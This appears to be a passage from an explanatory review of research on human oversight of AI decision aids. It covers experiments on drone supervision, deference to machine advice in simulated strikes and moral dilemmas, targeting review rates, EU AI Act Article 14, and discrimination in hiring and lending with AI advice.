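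Without explanations, $h$ was 0.400 and $f$ was 0.301, so by the break-even formula, $f/(f+h)$, overrides would reduce errors only if the advice were wrong more than about 43% of the time. With explanations, the break-even point was still about 40%. For any reasonably accurate system, these participants would have made fewer errors by accepting every recommendation, and the explanations helped mainly by leading them to accept more of its advice.

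Looking at evidence may affect supervisors differently from reading an explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the AI's explanations more tended to say they relied on the AI more, while those who used the underlying evidence more tended to say they relied on the AI less. These are correlations, and people who already distrust an AI may be more inclined to look at the evidence. An experiment with the firefighting robot could test whether seeing the evidence reduces reliance by showing half the supervisors a camera view of the room and the other half the usual chart, with some of the robot's decisions deliberately wrong.

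## A drone supervisor with fewer options to choose from

Besides giving supervisors explanations, an interface can change what they can do, for example by disabling actions that an AI classifies as unsafe. This may prevent mistakes, but it also takes part of the decision away from the person who may have to answer for it. *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how such restrictions affect people's sense of responsibility, in which 274 participants recruited online supervised a simulated delivery drone. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, gives more detail on the participants' accuracy and motivation.

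### Ten flights

Participants watched ten 40-second videos of a drone flying by itself. The screen showed its camera view and icons for values such as altitude, battery level, wind speed and distance to the nearest obstacle. After 30 seconds, a sound signalled a critical situation and the relevant icons lit up. The problem was bad weather, an obstacle or a technical fault. Ten seconds later, the video disappeared and six actions appeared: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a particular place. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

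A simulated AI left six, four, two or one of these actions selectable and greyed out the rest. Each participant used only one version. In the first nine flights, exactly one action saved the drone, and the AI always left it selectable. In the two- and four-option versions, the AI also left the wrong actions that people had chosen most often in an earlier study. After each decision, participants explained their reasoning in writing and learned whether the drone had survived.

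In the tenth flight, every action led to a crash, although some looked plausible. The researchers wanted everyone to experience at least one crash so that they could ask who was responsible for it.

### Accuracy and speed

People with one selectable action chose correctly more often and faster than any other group. The gain in accuracy was almost guaranteed, because they only had to accept the right answer. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in accuracy or speed.

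The two papers report these comparisons as statistical tests and box plots but don't give average accuracies. A regression in the 2024 paper implies roughly the following figures for the groups that had a choice. The regression's standard errors suggest that the last two columns are averages over several flights.

| Selectable actions | Expected from guessing | Flight 1 | Flights 2–5 | Flights 6–9 |
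|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 17% | 33% | 50% | 61% |
| Four | 25% | 46% | 57% | 60% |
| Two | 50% | 48% | 70% | 62% |

Over all nine flights, these figures average about 53% with six options, 57% with four and 64% with two. The 2026 paper's conclusion that accuracy did not fall as the number of options rose is too strong. The 2024 paper mentions a visible downward trend, and in its regression, people with six options did significantly worse at the start than people with two. With fewer than 70 people in each group, the overall tests could easily have missed a moderate difference.

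The choice of which actions to disable probably limited the benefit. When the AI cut the options from six to two, it removed the mistakes that people seldom made and left the most tempting one. Accuracy rose sharply only when the AI removed that one too.

The results also depend on an AI that never disabled the right action. Let $r$ be the probability that the right action stays selectable, and $s$ the probability that the supervisor chooses it if it does. The drone then survives with probability $rs$. With six options, $r$ is 1 and $s$ was about 0.53. With one option, people deliberately rejected the action in 22 of about 700 decisions, which suggests an $s$ of around 0.97. The one-option screen would therefore save more drones than the six-option screen whenever

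$$r > \frac{0.53}{0.97} \approx 0.55$$

So even an AI that was wrong 40% of the time would have done better than these novices did with a free choice. But for a skilled pilot who chose correctly 95% of the time with all six actions available, the one-option screen would be better only if the AI were right about 98% of the time. These calculations assume that people would keep accepting the only available action after seeing it fail, which the experiment did not test.

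### How responsible people felt

After the final crash, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale. People with one option felt less responsible than people with two, four or six, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. People with one option were also less inclined to think that they had caused the crash, could have prevented it, or could have foreseen it or understood why it happened.

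The 2026 paper is inconsistent about whether people blamed the AI more when they had no choice. The abstract reports that judgements about the AI and its developer did not change between conditions. But the results section reports a significant difference in ratings of the AI between the one-option and six-option groups, though none for the developer. It is therefore unclear whether the missing responsibility moved to the AI or people thought that nobody had it.

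The groups also had different experiences before the final crash. For most people with one option, it was the first crash, after the AI had been right nine times. If the estimates above are roughly right, the others had already crashed three or four drones through their own choices. They therefore had reason to suspect that they had made another mistake, whereas people who had only accepted correct recommendations had reason to suspect the AI. Researchers could separate the effect of earlier crashes from the effect of having fewer options by making the unavoidable crash happen on the first flight, or by letting the AI make mistakes earlier.

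Nobody could have saved the tenth drone, whichever screen they had. People with several options presumably believed another action would have worked, so some of the responsibility they felt was based on a false belief. The people with one option judged their situation more accurately on this point.

### Knowledge and causal contribution

Faas and colleagues interpret their results using two conditions that philosophers commonly place on moral responsibility. The *causal condition* is that the person's action or inaction contributed to the outcome. The *epistemic condition* is that the person understood the situation well enough.

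Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition of effective supervision on similar conditions. Since the main aim of supervision is to reduce risks, they ask what a person needs in order to do that:

- *causal power*: some action available to the person would make a relevant difference;
- *epistemic access*: the person knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it;
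- *self-control*: the person can decide on an action and carry it out;
- *fitting intentions*: the person wants to reduce the risk and gives other people's interests their proper weight.

On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible, and a supervisor who also has fitting intentions is effective. All four conditions can be met to different degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the job.

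Supervisors with six options had causal power in the first nine flights because their choice decided whether the drone survived. But their epistemic access was poor at first. Only about a third chose correctly in the first flight, and the instructions omitted how much wind the drone could withstand. Having all the controls therefore didn't make them effective.

The supervisors with two or four options had the same power to save the drone as long as the AI left the right action selectable. The greyed-out buttons also gave them some information by ruling out wrong answers. But if the AI disabled the right action, a supervisor who knew what to do would be unable to do it.

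Supervisors with one option still affected the outcome, because the drone crashed if they rejected the action. But this power was of little use for supervision, because they could save the drone only when the AI was already right, and could do so without understanding the situation. The chance that a supervisor corrects a wrong decision, $h$ in the error model, is therefore zero on this screen. By Douer and Meyer's measure, a person who nearly always accepts the only action offered also has almost no share in the outcome.

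Real supervisors can also have the power to change an outcome without access to the information they need to decide. During the Iraq war, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. Cummings (2006) recounts in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that the operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Their displays were confusing and often wrong, and they lacked training. They could have prevented the deaths with a veto, but they had little chance of knowing when to use it.

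Restricting people's options may also weaken their intentions over time. In the drone experiment, people with one option found the work less meaningful than people with six. According to the 2024 regression, the gap grew from about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale after the first flight to 0.7 after the ninth. Motivation did not differ, but people had used the system for only about ten minutes. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that supervisors are more likely to want to do their job well if it is motivating and satisfying, although this won't stop people who have conflicting interests. Faas and colleagues also cite a case study of loan officers who mainly entered data into an AI system and passed on its decisions. The officers started manipulating the data to regain some influence over the results.

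Among people with a choice, those who felt more autonomous were more accurate, by about 5 percentage points for each point on the autonomy scale. This is weak evidence that autonomy improves decisions, because participants learned whether the drone had survived before they rated their autonomy, and success may have made them feel more autonomous.

### Removing options without removing the choice

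Only the one-option screen clearly improved accuracy, and it did so by removing the choice that gave people a reason to feel responsible. This leaves designers with a dilemma if the operator wants a person to be responsible for the drone. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when the safest interface makes no real use of the human.

The paper's answer to the dilemma is that designers can remove ineffective options as long as a meaningful choice remains, since people with two options felt about as responsible as people with six. This could be useful when too many buttons slow people down. But the experiment found no clear gain in accuracy from removing options, perhaps because of how it chose the ones that remained. If the remaining wrong option is tempting, people will often choose it. If it is obviously wrong, accuracy will improve, but the supervisor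 will have no real alternative to the AI's answer.

Faas and colleagues recognise the second danger and warn against sham choices, which designers might add just to make supervisors feel responsible. Sterz and colleagues call these *pseudo-options*, which seem to let a person influence the system but make no relevant difference, such as a stop button that doesn't work. They distinguish pseudo-options from real options that are merely unattractive, such as halting a production line for no reason.

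The reject option on the drone screen falls between the two. When the AI is right, rejecting its only action has a terrible effect. When the AI is wrong, the drone crashes either way, so rejecting makes no difference in the cases where supervision should help. Faas and colleagues consider it a pseudo-choice and think this is why so few people used it.

The same difficulty arises under the European Union's AI Act. Faas and colleagues suggest that a screen on which people can only approve or ignore a recommendation might meet the Act's requirement for human involvement. But Article 14, as Sterz and colleagues quote it, requires measures that let people disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and stop the system in a safe state. The drone supervisor with one option can disregard the recommendation but can't replace it, and refusing it leads to a crash. However, the Act requires these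 measures only where they are appropriate and proportionate.

A more promising way to shorten the list is to vary its length with the machine's confidence. Sterz and colleagues describe a method called *conformal prediction*, in which the machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set has only one member, the machine decides by itself. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, people chose more accurately when they had to stay within the set. Even at a guaranteed probability of 95%, though, the set could leave out the right answer in one case in twenty, so a supervisor would need some way to reach the missing actions, such as an extra click to unlock them.

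All of this assumes that someone can tell which options are useless. Each of the first nine drone flights had one right answer, and the supervisor had to find it in time. A firefighting robot that greyed out "rescue the victim first" might remove a choice that many firefighters would defend. Such an interface would settle a conflict between values before the supervisor saw it, even if it still offered two or three other options.

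### Distance from harm

Cummings argues that interfaces can weaken people's sense of responsibility even when they do have a real choice. An interface may act as a *moral buffer* that lets people distance themselves from the harm they cause. Part of this distance comes from not seeing the victims. In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. By Cummings's account, 70% refused when they could see the person, compared with 35% when the person was in a remote place. Someone who launches a missile at a target a thousand miles away sees even less of the victims. Cummings also criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, because it made planning people's deaths feel like a game.

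The other part comes from treating the computer as the decision-maker. Her example is APACHE, a hospital system that helps determine when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but overworked staff who had seen it make many accurate predictions might come to treat its output as the decision. A doctor could then say that the computer had turned off the life support.

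A drone supervisor who has only one option is largely right to say that the system chose the action, but a doctor who could have decided otherwise would be wrong to say the same. Both would score low on a questionnaire about how responsible they felt, although only the doctor is evading a responsibility she has. To tell these cases apart, researchers also need to record what each person could have done.

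The drone experiment tested only the loss of choice, since supervisors were equally far from any harm whichever of the four screens they used. The people with one option felt less responsible even though they had to explain every decision in writing. In an earlier study that Cummings describes, people who had to justify their strategies and results in a flight simulator made fewer errors from over-reliance and performed better overall. Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can also do harm. Supervisors who must file a report whenever they override the system may let a bad output stand because they doubt they could explain the override.

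### The operator who gets the blame

An article in MIT Technology Review distinguishes between who deserves blame for an automated system's failure and who gets it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has studied who gets it, and her *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) introduced that term for operators who are blamed for failures they could hardly control. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, but a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense.

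One of her cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. After a maintenance fault shut down the reactor, a relief valve opened as intended but then jammed, and cooling water drained away. Other valves that should have let water in were closed because of a mistake during a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the water level, so they inferred it from another tank. That tank stayed full, and they concluded there was too much water. They therefore shut off the remaining emergency pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

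Newspapers blamed human error, and the presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the people who designed a control room with misleading information and the managers who had ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that morning. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the operators had causal power without epistemic access. The automatic system had information about the water level that the operators lacked.

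Other people blamed the operators at Three Mile Island, whereas in the tenth drone flight, supervisors with several options blamed themselves for a crash they could not have prevented. A company that kept a few plausible buttons on the screen could therefore end up with supervisors who readily accept blame for its system's failures. With a one-option screen, by contrast, the supervisor may not feel responsible, but the log still shows that a person approved the action. Investigators could judge both cases more fairly if the log also recorded which actions the interface had disabled, what information it showed and how many seconds the supervisor had to respond.

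## Use-of-force and rescue decisions when the machine disagrees

Drone supervisors with six options could act on their own judgement, without a recommendation on the screen. A machine that advises on air strikes or rescues recommends an action, sometimes after the supervisor has reached the opposite conclusion. In experiments, people in this position often change their minds even when the machine's advice is worthless. Changing one's mind can still be reasonable, depending on what the supervisor knows about the machine and whether the disagreement is about facts or values.

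### Random advice on simulated drone strikes

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked people to operate a simulated military drone over 12 destinations, some occupied by enemies and others by civilian allies. At each destination, participants saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four carried an enemy symbol and four an ally symbol. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried.

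Participants answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A robot then gave its own assessment, and they did both again before either firing a missile or withdrawing. The robot had told them that it was fallible and that the decisions were theirs. In fact, it did not process the pictures, and it disagreed with half of each person's answers whether or not they were right. Participants did not learn during the task which answers were correct.

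To make participants take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the devastation from a drone strike. They told participants that surviving enemies would harm civilians, so never firing was not a safe choice. The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 135 students, and the second online with 423 people in the United States.

| | Laboratory | Online |
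|---|---|---|
| First identification correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Reversed identification when the robot agreed | 1.2% | 2.2% |
| Reversed identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Reversed the decision to fire or withdraw when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final identification correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points when the robot disagreed. Since it disagreed only half the time, accuracy across all trials fell by roughly 9 points in the laboratory and 12 online.

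The students had some sense of when they were wrong. If their initial accuracy was the same whether or not the robot later disagreed, the laboratory figures imply that they gave up 72% of their wrong identifications and 53% of their right ones. Their accuracy still fell because they had started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Holbrook and colleagues report that online participants also gave up wrong answers more readily than right ones, but the online percentages imply the opposite (62% of wrong answers and 70% of right ones), so one of the published figures may be mistaken.

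The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, but agreement raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100. People who kept their answer despite disagreement became 8 to 9 points less confident. Those who switched ended up about as confident as they had been before, at 48 in the laboratory and 54 online.

People were less willing to reverse an identification of allies than one of enemies, which suggests that a machine is less likely to persuade people to strike than to hold fire. Wolff's dissertation, described below, reports a similar result for moral dilemmas.

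Making the machine humanlike had little effect on people's decisions. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot with a moving face and hands had no more influence than its image projected on a screen. Online, people reversed 67.9% of identifications when a humanlike robot disagreed, 68.9% when a plain machine with the same conversational voice did, and 65.1% when the machine showed its assessments in a text box. The gap between the humanlike robot and the text box is only about 1.2 standard errors, even if each decision is treated as independent, so these results only weakly support the paper's conclusion that humanlike interaction modestly increases trust. Replacing a talking robot with a text box would therefore not stop people from deferring to the machine.

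Holbrook and colleagues suggest cognitive forcing as a possible remedy. However, their participants already had to commit to an answer, with no time limit, before they heard the robot, and they still reversed most of the answers it disagreed with.

The researchers stress that the task also has little in common with real targeting. Participants revised their memory of a symbol, not their view of when killing is justified.

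### Three reasons to switch

A supervisor may treat the machine's disagreement as *evidence* that they have made a mistake. They may instead *give way*, accepting the machine's advice because they are unsure and want the matter settled, without judging how reliable the machine is. Or they may *shift responsibility*, following the machine so that some of the blame falls on it.

Treating advice as evidence can be perfectly rational. Suppose there are two possible answers, the supervisor is right with probability $p$ and the machine with probability $q$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the supervisor is right is

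$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

This is below one half whenever $q$ is greater than $p$. If both errors are equally bad, the supervisor should switch whenever the machine is more likely to be right than they are. Someone who is 60% sure that a building holds allies should switch if a machine that is right 70% of the time identifies enemies, and should then be 61% sure that it holds enemies. Switching without becoming more confident, as people did in the laboratory, can therefore be a sensible use of evidence.

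In the online experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, so it made sense for them to switch. They were wrong to think the robot was better, but 12 trials gave them little chance to find out. A robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time on about four trials in 12, and the random robot disagreed on six. Six disagreements are only about twice as likely with a random robot as with the accurate one.

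The same readiness to switch would have been useful with a better machine. If the students had responded in the same way to a robot that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would have risen from 72% to about 86%. A robot that was right about 66% of the time would have left their accuracy unchanged. An interface that showed the robot's past accuracy on similar pictures would have given the students the information they needed most. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* describes a command-and-control task in which a decision aid improved people's choices when it was right and led them into mistakes when it was wrong.

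People who rated the robot as more intelligent were also more likely to reverse their decisions, which supports the evidence explanation. But they gave these ratings after the task, so someone who had just deferred to the robot several times may have rated it highly to justify deferring.

Initial confidence mattered too. In the laboratory, people who kept their answer when the machine disagreed had started with a confidence of 66 out of 100, compared with 49 for those who switched. This could be because unsure people have more reason to treat the disagreement as evidence, or because they are more inclined to give way to relieve their doubt.

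*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision Making in Military Contexts*, an occasional paper published by the Australian Army, reports a contrary result that confidence may also explain. Participants in its experiments chose whether to shoot, with or without AI that interprets images. The AI made no significant difference in fairly simple battlefield situations, where people trusted what they could see for themselves. The paper concludes that some of the worry about such systems is premature, and that the hope of more ethical decisions may also be unfounded. The result applies only to these simpler situations, where a supervisor needs the least help.

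### When the disagreement is about values

Whether a picture carried the enemy symbol was a question of fact that a machine could answer correctly. In a rescue, the supervisor and the machine may have the same facts and still choose different actions.

In *Capable but Amoral?* (2022), Tolmeijer, Christen and colleagues gave choices of this kind to 428 people recruited online. Some participants had to deliver gas masks by drone after an explosion at a chemical factory, and could reach only one location in time. In one example, the options were an 83% chance of saving 34 people, a 51% chance of saving 87 and a 48% chance of saving 92. Others had to shoot down a terrorist's drone before it reached a football stadium, and chose where the wreckage would fall, which might kill people there. Participants had 30 seconds for each decision.

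Each participant faced four decisions with a simulated human expert and four with a simulated AI expert. Some participants were in the loop, making the decision themselves with the expert's advice, while others were on the loop and could veto the expert's decision. Neither expert recommended a clearly bad option. Half the recommendations were for the option most likely to succeed, and half were for the option with the best expected result.

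Whether the expert advised or decided made no detectable difference to people's trust in the experts, their reliance on them or their own sense of responsibility. The expert's role significantly affected only how responsible people held the AI's programmer, and that effect was tiny overall. However, the 95% confidence interval for reliance runs from almost no effect to about a doubling of the odds, so the experiment does not rule out an important difference between approving and vetoing.

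Whether the expert was an AI or a human mattered more. People rated the AI as more capable than the human expert (5.66 compared with 5.15 on the trust scale) but less morally trustworthy (4.46 compared with 5.00). On average, about 121 people marked each moral item as not applicable to the AI, compared with about 45 for the human. Many people apparently did not think the AI could be sincere or have integrity.

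People still often followed the AI's recommendation. In the first two decisions, they departed from the AI's choice 52% and 55% of the time and from the human's 50% and 49% of the time, with no significant difference. In the last two, they departed from the AI's choice less often (39% and 38%) than from the human's (46% and 43%). They may have grown more comfortable with the AI over time, or the later problems may have suited it better. Because people saw the recommendation before they chose, we can't tell how many would have picked the same option without it.

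None of this measures over-reliance, because reasonable people could choose any of the recommended options. The gas-mask example shows when it makes sense to change one's mind about such a choice. The expected number of survivors is about 28 with the first option and 44 with each of the others. A supervisor who picked the first because 83% looked impressive, without doing the multiplication, has good reason to switch when the machine points out the difference. A supervisor who did the multiplication but cares more about being nearly certain to save somebody learns nothing from the machine's disagreement unless it comes with a new consideration. The machine's accuracy at arithmetic or image recognition is no evidence that it weighs these values better.

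### Moral advice from a machine people had reason to distrust

*Zombies in the Loop?* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2022) tested in online experiments whether what people know about an algorithm affects whether they follow its advice on an ethical dilemma. People followed the advice when they knew nothing about the data used to train the algorithm, and also when they learned something about it that warranted distrust. If people treat advice as evidence, they should follow it less when they learn that the adviser is unreliable. A 2021 version of the paper reported that people followed a transparent algorithm and an opaque one alike.

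Krügel's *AI-Powered Moral Advisors* describes a series of studies on recruitment, organ donation and criminal prosecution. Participants chose between a more ethical and a less ethical option after an adviser had declared the less ethical one acceptable or unacceptable. They followed AI advisers about as much as human ones. In *Humans Follow AI-Advice by (un-)trustworthy Virtual Agents in Ethical Healthcare Decisions*, Dübeler, Schütze and colleagues (2025) also found that people follow moral advice from virtual agents in healthcare.

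In a 2026 experiment, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl found that people accepted moral advice about equally readily whether or not it came with reasons. This was true both when people believed the advice came from a chatbot and when they believed it came from a moral adviser. If the evidence explanation is right, good reasons should make advice more persuasive, unless people found the reasons weak or had already thought of them. The researchers suggest that advice from any source gives people an easy way out of a dilemma, which is close to what this section calls giving way.

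A supervisor who has carefully considered two options and finds them equally good loses nothing by letting a machine break the tie, just as they would lose nothing by tossing a coin. But software, unlike a coin, can favor one kind of option. If hundreds of supervisors use the same software to break ties, any bias in it will push all those decisions in the same direction, even though each one looks defensible by itself.

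People also resist some kinds of moral advice. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff presented people with nine dilemmas about sacrificing someone to save others. *Deontological* advice, which treats some acts as wrong even if they bring about more good, made people more likely to choose accordingly. *Utilitarian* advice, which favours the best overall result, had little effect. Advice from AI and from people was about equally influential. In a second study, which added everyday dilemmas, both altruistic and egoistic (selfish) advice changed people's choices. If people had only wanted a way out of the sacrificial dilemmas, they would have accepted either kind of advice, which suggests that they are less willing to follow advice to do harm.

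People may not accurately report why they change a decision after hearing advice. Participants in the field study *Robots in the moral loop* received advice on a military dilemma from a robot or a person. Several doubted that the robot could understand morality, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None said they had followed the advice blindly, and those who complied gave their own reasons, such as that fewer deaths were better. The advice may have prompted them to think again, which is a good use of it, or they may have found their reasons afterwards. An experimenter could test this by asking people to list the considerations on each side before they hear the advice, then checking whether those who switch cite anything new.

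### Responsibility and the sense of agency

People may also follow a machine because it makes the decision feel less like their own. Psychologists call the feeling of controlling one's actions and, through them, events in the world the *sense of agency*. They can measure it explicitly by asking people how responsible or in control they felt. A common implicit measure is to ask people how much time passed between an action and its effect, because the interval tends to seem shorter when they feel they caused the effect.

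In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) tested military cadets who played drone operators. The cadets decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. Some situations were morally difficult and others had a clear answer. The cadets made these decisions without AI, with an aggressive AI and with a conservative AI.

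The AI's input influenced the cadets' decisions in the morally difficult situations. An army could therefore change how often its operators attack by adjusting how aggressive its software is, even if every operator remains free to refuse. The cadets also reported feeling less responsible with either AI than without one. Their implicit agency was higher in the morally difficult situations than in the others, but this result compares types of situation, so it does not show that they implicitly felt more agency when the AI was helping.

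A follow-up by the same researchers, *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), added time pressure. Thirty-six cadets and officers had either 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether to attack, with or without AI advice. They attacked in 60% of the morally difficult trials, where an attack would kill enemies but might harm civilians, and holding back might endanger allied troops. They attacked in 96% of the trials where an attack was clearly justified and 2% of those where it was clearly wrong.

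On a scale from −100 to 100, participants rated their responsibility at 69 with AI and 75 without it. They rated it at 71 with 4 seconds and 73 with 15 seconds. These differences are small, and participants felt largely responsible in every condition.

Neither AI advice nor time pressure had a reported effect on how often participants attacked. The researchers still take the lower sense of responsibility under time pressure as support for the idea that time pressure leads to over-reliance. The experiment provides little evidence for this, because the percentage of attacks doesn't show how often people followed the advice. If the AI sometimes recommended attacking and sometimes holding back, people could have followed it every time without changing the average. A direct test would count how often people accept wrong recommendations in the trials with a clear answer.

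A lower sense of responsibility may also result from following a machine rather than being the reason people follow it. Or it may be a fair recognition that something else contributed to the decision, as it partly was for the drone supervisors who had only one option.

Tolmeijer and colleagues found no sign that people shift blame more readily to an AI than to a human expert. Participants held themselves equally responsible whichever they worked with. On a scale from 1 to 7, they held the AI much less responsible than the human expert (2.64 compared with 4.39), and attributed some responsibility to the AI's programmer and seller (3.69 and 3.81). However, every participant worked with one of the two, so having an adviser of either kind may have reduced how responsible people felt.

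*Strategic delegation of moral decisions to AI* provides better evidence that people use machines to shift responsibility, because its participants could choose whether to involve one. They decided how much money to give a recipient. Those who involved an AI gave significantly less, and those who attributed more responsibility to the AI were more likely to involve it. Prosocial people were more likely to use the AI than selfish people, so the lower giving can't be explained by selfish people choosing it more often. Prosocial people presumably feel worse about keeping the money, so they have more to gain from an excuse.

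The person in that experiment wanted something and used a machine to help justify it. A supervisor who abandons a considered judgement about a strike may have no such temptation. To separate the explanations, an experiment could tell some supervisors that the machine is right 90% of the time and others that it is right half the time, and warn half of each group that investigators will hold them personally responsible for the result. If supervisors treat advice as evidence, the stated accuracy should matter most. If they are shifting responsibility, the warning should change how often they follow the advice. If they are giving way, neither should make much difference, and only their initial uncertainty should predict who switches.

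### Review time per target

All these experiments gave people one decision at a time. A system that proposes targets faster than people can examine them creates a different problem, because a supervisor may never form their own judgement that could conflict with the system's proposal.

Faris (2026), in *Algorithmic Targeting in the Iranian–Israeli Confrontation*, argues that how fast a system can produce proposals, relative to the time people need to examine them, limits meaningful human control more than the algorithm's sophistication does. One of the systems in the article is Lavender, which reportedly analysed data on 2.3 million residents of Gaza and generated up to 37,000 potential targets for the Israeli military.

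Suppose, purely for illustration, that a proper check of one target takes half an hour. Checking 37,000 would take 18,500 hours, or about 231 days for ten analysts who each work eight hours a day. If commanders wanted the whole list reviewed in 15 days, the analysts would have about two minutes per target. In general, if $N$ proposals arrive each day, a proper check takes $t$ hours, and the reviewers have $R$ hours between them, the share they can examine properly is at most

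$$a = \frac{R}{Nt}$$

When $N$ grows and $R$ doesn't, reviewers must either leave more proposals unexamined or hurry. If they hurry, they still nominally review every proposal, but $h$, the chance that a check catches a wrong one, falls.

Faris bases this argument on published sources, such as official documents and journalism, and does not measure how reviewers behave. Salatino and colleagues describe laboratory studies that offer some behavioural support. In one, participants had to assign unmanned vehicles to missions and could accept or reject automated advice. They detected fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25. In another, participants screened X-rays of luggage for 4.5 or 9 seconds. The shorter time affected their performance with or without a decision aid, and they agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. Neither study involved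 killing anyone or measured what happens when people review a long list over several days.

A longer review may not prevent many wrongful deaths, even if the argument about control is right. That depends on how often the proposals are wrong and whether reviewers have independent evidence to check them against. Two analysts with half an hour each will add little if they can see only the data the algorithm used. Faris proposes that governments regulate the pace of decisions and their review directly, instead of only asking whether a weapon is autonomous. A military could do this by capping the number of proposals per reviewer, but it would first have to measure how long people need to detect a wrong one.

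## Hiring, lending and honesty tasks that test the supervisor's own standards

Reviewers with enough time and good evidence can still decide badly if their own standards are poor. People who call for human supervision usually assume that a person has better moral judgement than the machine, and that a supervisor who notices unfair treatment will want to correct it. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with professionals who hire people or approve loans. Another team tested how honest people are when they can have a machine lie for them.

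### What European law expects of the supervisor

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit, so that people can oversee them effectively. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, including those to fundamental rights. Supervisors must be able to understand the system, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias and decide not to use the system. They must also be able to override its output and stop it safely, which the drone supervisors with only one option could not do.

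These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed the Act's high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Article 14 covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, so a person overseeing hiring software has to watch for both unfair and mistaken recommendations. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* asks whether that person is bound by the software provider's interpretation of fairness. As with the last hospital bed, the choice of standard determines which recommendations count as unfair. Without an agreed standard, it is also hard to prove that automation bias distorted a decision, and the paper considers expert testimony the only workable proof for now.

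### Fair and discriminatory advice

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports a Joint Research Centre experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in the two countries as applicants. The applicants had five minutes to add up as many sets of four numbers as they could. They also decided how much they would repay if someone lent them 100 points that they turned into 300.

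The professionals then chose between two of these applicants at a time, 12 times. They saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. Human-resources professionals hired people for the adding task and earned more if the person they chose had completed more sums. Bankers received whatever the borrower they chose had decided to repay.

About a third of the professionals decided alone. The rest saw an AI's grades for each applicant's characteristics and an overall grade. Some had a fair AI, which left out gender and nationality, and others had a discriminatory AI, which the researchers also call "generic". It used both, strongly favouring men and slightly favouring Germans. The researchers told participants which kind they had, and warned those with the discriminatory AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

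The researchers expected participants to follow the fair AI more often, but participants seldom followed either AI, and followed both about equally. Even when the AI graded one applicant two levels above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In an earlier summary, the Commission team behind the experiment said that overseers had largely ignored the advice (EU Policy Lab, 2024).

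Afterwards, the professionals rated the two AIs about equally fair, although they had been told that one could lead them to discriminate. Those who said they had relied on the AI were not significantly more likely to have followed it. Article 14 depends on overseers being aware of how a system influences them, and these professionals seem to have been largely unaware of it.

| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Discriminatory AI |
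|---|---|---|---|
| Points repaid by the borrowers people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Points repaid by the borrowers the AI recommended | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Sums completed by the workers people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums completed by the workers the AI recommended | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than picking applicants at random, and AI advice didn't improve their choices, though they would have earned more by following it. The table probably overstates how good the AI was, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 applicants it later graded and did not test it on new ones. Its advantage might shrink if a bank used it on new applicants.

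### What happened to women and Italians

Without AI, the professionals slightly favoured women. One of the report's regressions implies that they chose a woman over an otherwise similar man about 54% of the time. Nationality mattered more to the German professionals than to the Italians. The same regression implies that the Germans chose an Italian over a similar German about 44% of the time, while the Italians did so about 51% of the time.

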